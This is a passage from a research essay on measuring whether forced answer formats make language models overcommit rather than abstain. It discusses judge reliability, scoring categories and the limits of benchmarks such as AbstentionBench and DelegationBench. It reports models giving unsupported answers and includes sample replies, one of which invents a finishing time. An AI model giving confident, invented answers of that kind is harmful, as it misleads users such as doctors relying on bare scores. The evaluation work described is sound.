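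It probably isn't the whole explanation, because later work has similar findings. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models abstained less often on impossible or ambiguous robot instructions when they reasoned more. *Abstain-R1* found that stronger reasoning models were not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to indicate this in their answers. Running all three arms with reasoning on and off would show whether reasoning also makes models more likely to overcommit to fit a format.

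### Scoring the answers

Scoring is easiest when the researcher has removed the evidence, because any definite answer is then unsupported. But removing text doesn't always make a question unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues rejected one dataset because many of its questions still made sense and had answers without the missing context. De and Pavuluri checked their transcripts for clues to pain by training simple classifiers to detect it. A classifier that used the sound of the voice scored 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, but one that used the words scored 0.49. A simple classifier could miss a subtle clue, so the better evidence that the words don't reveal pain is that the speakers read fixed sentences in random order.

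A program can score most restricted answers, but prose needs a human or AI judge, whose mistakes affect only the prose results. Suppose a model gives unsupported answers 80% of the time in both prose and a form, and the judge misses a tenth of those in prose. The measured rate for prose falls to 72%, so the form appears to increase unsupported answers by 8 percentage points when it has no effect.

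The judge in AbstentionBench matched human labels 88% of the time, so errors of this size are realistic. Raw agreement can also make a judge look more reliable than it is when most answers fall into the same category. For example, the 93% agreement between Usman's two judges corresponds to only 0.61 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers should therefore check a sample of answers from every arm without knowing which model wrote them.

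AbstentionBench's AI judge also had a restrictive answer format. It had to answer "yes" or "no", while human annotators could label a reply as a full abstention, a partial abstention or neither. The judge's instructions also included the label for whether the model should have abstained, which could have biased its verdict. A judge for a format test should have a category for partial abstentions and shouldn't see that label.

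For the incomplete backup log, the categories could work like this:

| Reply | Category |
|---|---|
| "It started at 2:00, but the log doesn't show whether it finished." | Supported partial answer |
| "Yes, but that's a guess." | Marked guess |
| "Yes, though logs can be wrong." | Unsupported; the caveat doesn't mention the missing entry |
| "Probably. It finished at 2:31." | Unsupported; the time is invented |

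Answers marked as guesses mislead less than unqualified ones, so they should be counted separately. Reporting results with and without them shows how much they affect the measured rate of overcommitment. Under pressure from authority, GPT-5.2 gave a pain score in 43% of trials but stated a confidence of 0.7 or more in only 1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a score in 63% of trials and stated that much confidence in 53%. Treating every score as equally bad would hide most of the difference between the two models.

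But a guess counts as marked only if the warning reaches the reader. These models stated their confidence in a separate JSON field. If the next program saves the pain score and discards the confidence, a doctor will see the same bare number from either model.

### What these tests leave out

PhantomFill and DelegationBench use invented situations, so they can't show how often a format makes a model overcommit in everyday use. *EARS* (2026) also warns that questions altered to be unanswerable may not resemble what users really ask. Some prose tests do use real questions. For example, *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* includes CREPE, a set of user questions based on false assumptions. Researchers could run such questions through the three arms after checking which ones have no supported answer.

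The tests described here also don't cover requests for a single cause. A server failure that needed both a full disk and a disabled alert would make a good item. Researchers could ask the model for a prose explanation in one arm, for either one cause or "several" in another, and for exactly one cause in a third. The control would be a failure that had only one cause.

These tests also don't show what happens when a user rejects a qualified answer and repeats, "Just yes or no." DelegationBench includes tasks with up to three turns, but they test whether an agent acts or asks a question, not whether it drops its qualifications when a user repeats a format demand. A longer test could record the turn at which a model gives a bare answer, and whether the user had already accepted that the answer would be a guess.

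Finally, these scores measure the model's output, not what readers believe after seeing it. A researcher could show people the answers from each arm and ask how likely they think it is that the backup finished. The gap between their estimates and the 0.55 that the log supports would show how far each answer misled them. The researcher could also tell half of the readers that the model had to choose between "yes" and "no", to see how much that warning narrows the gap.
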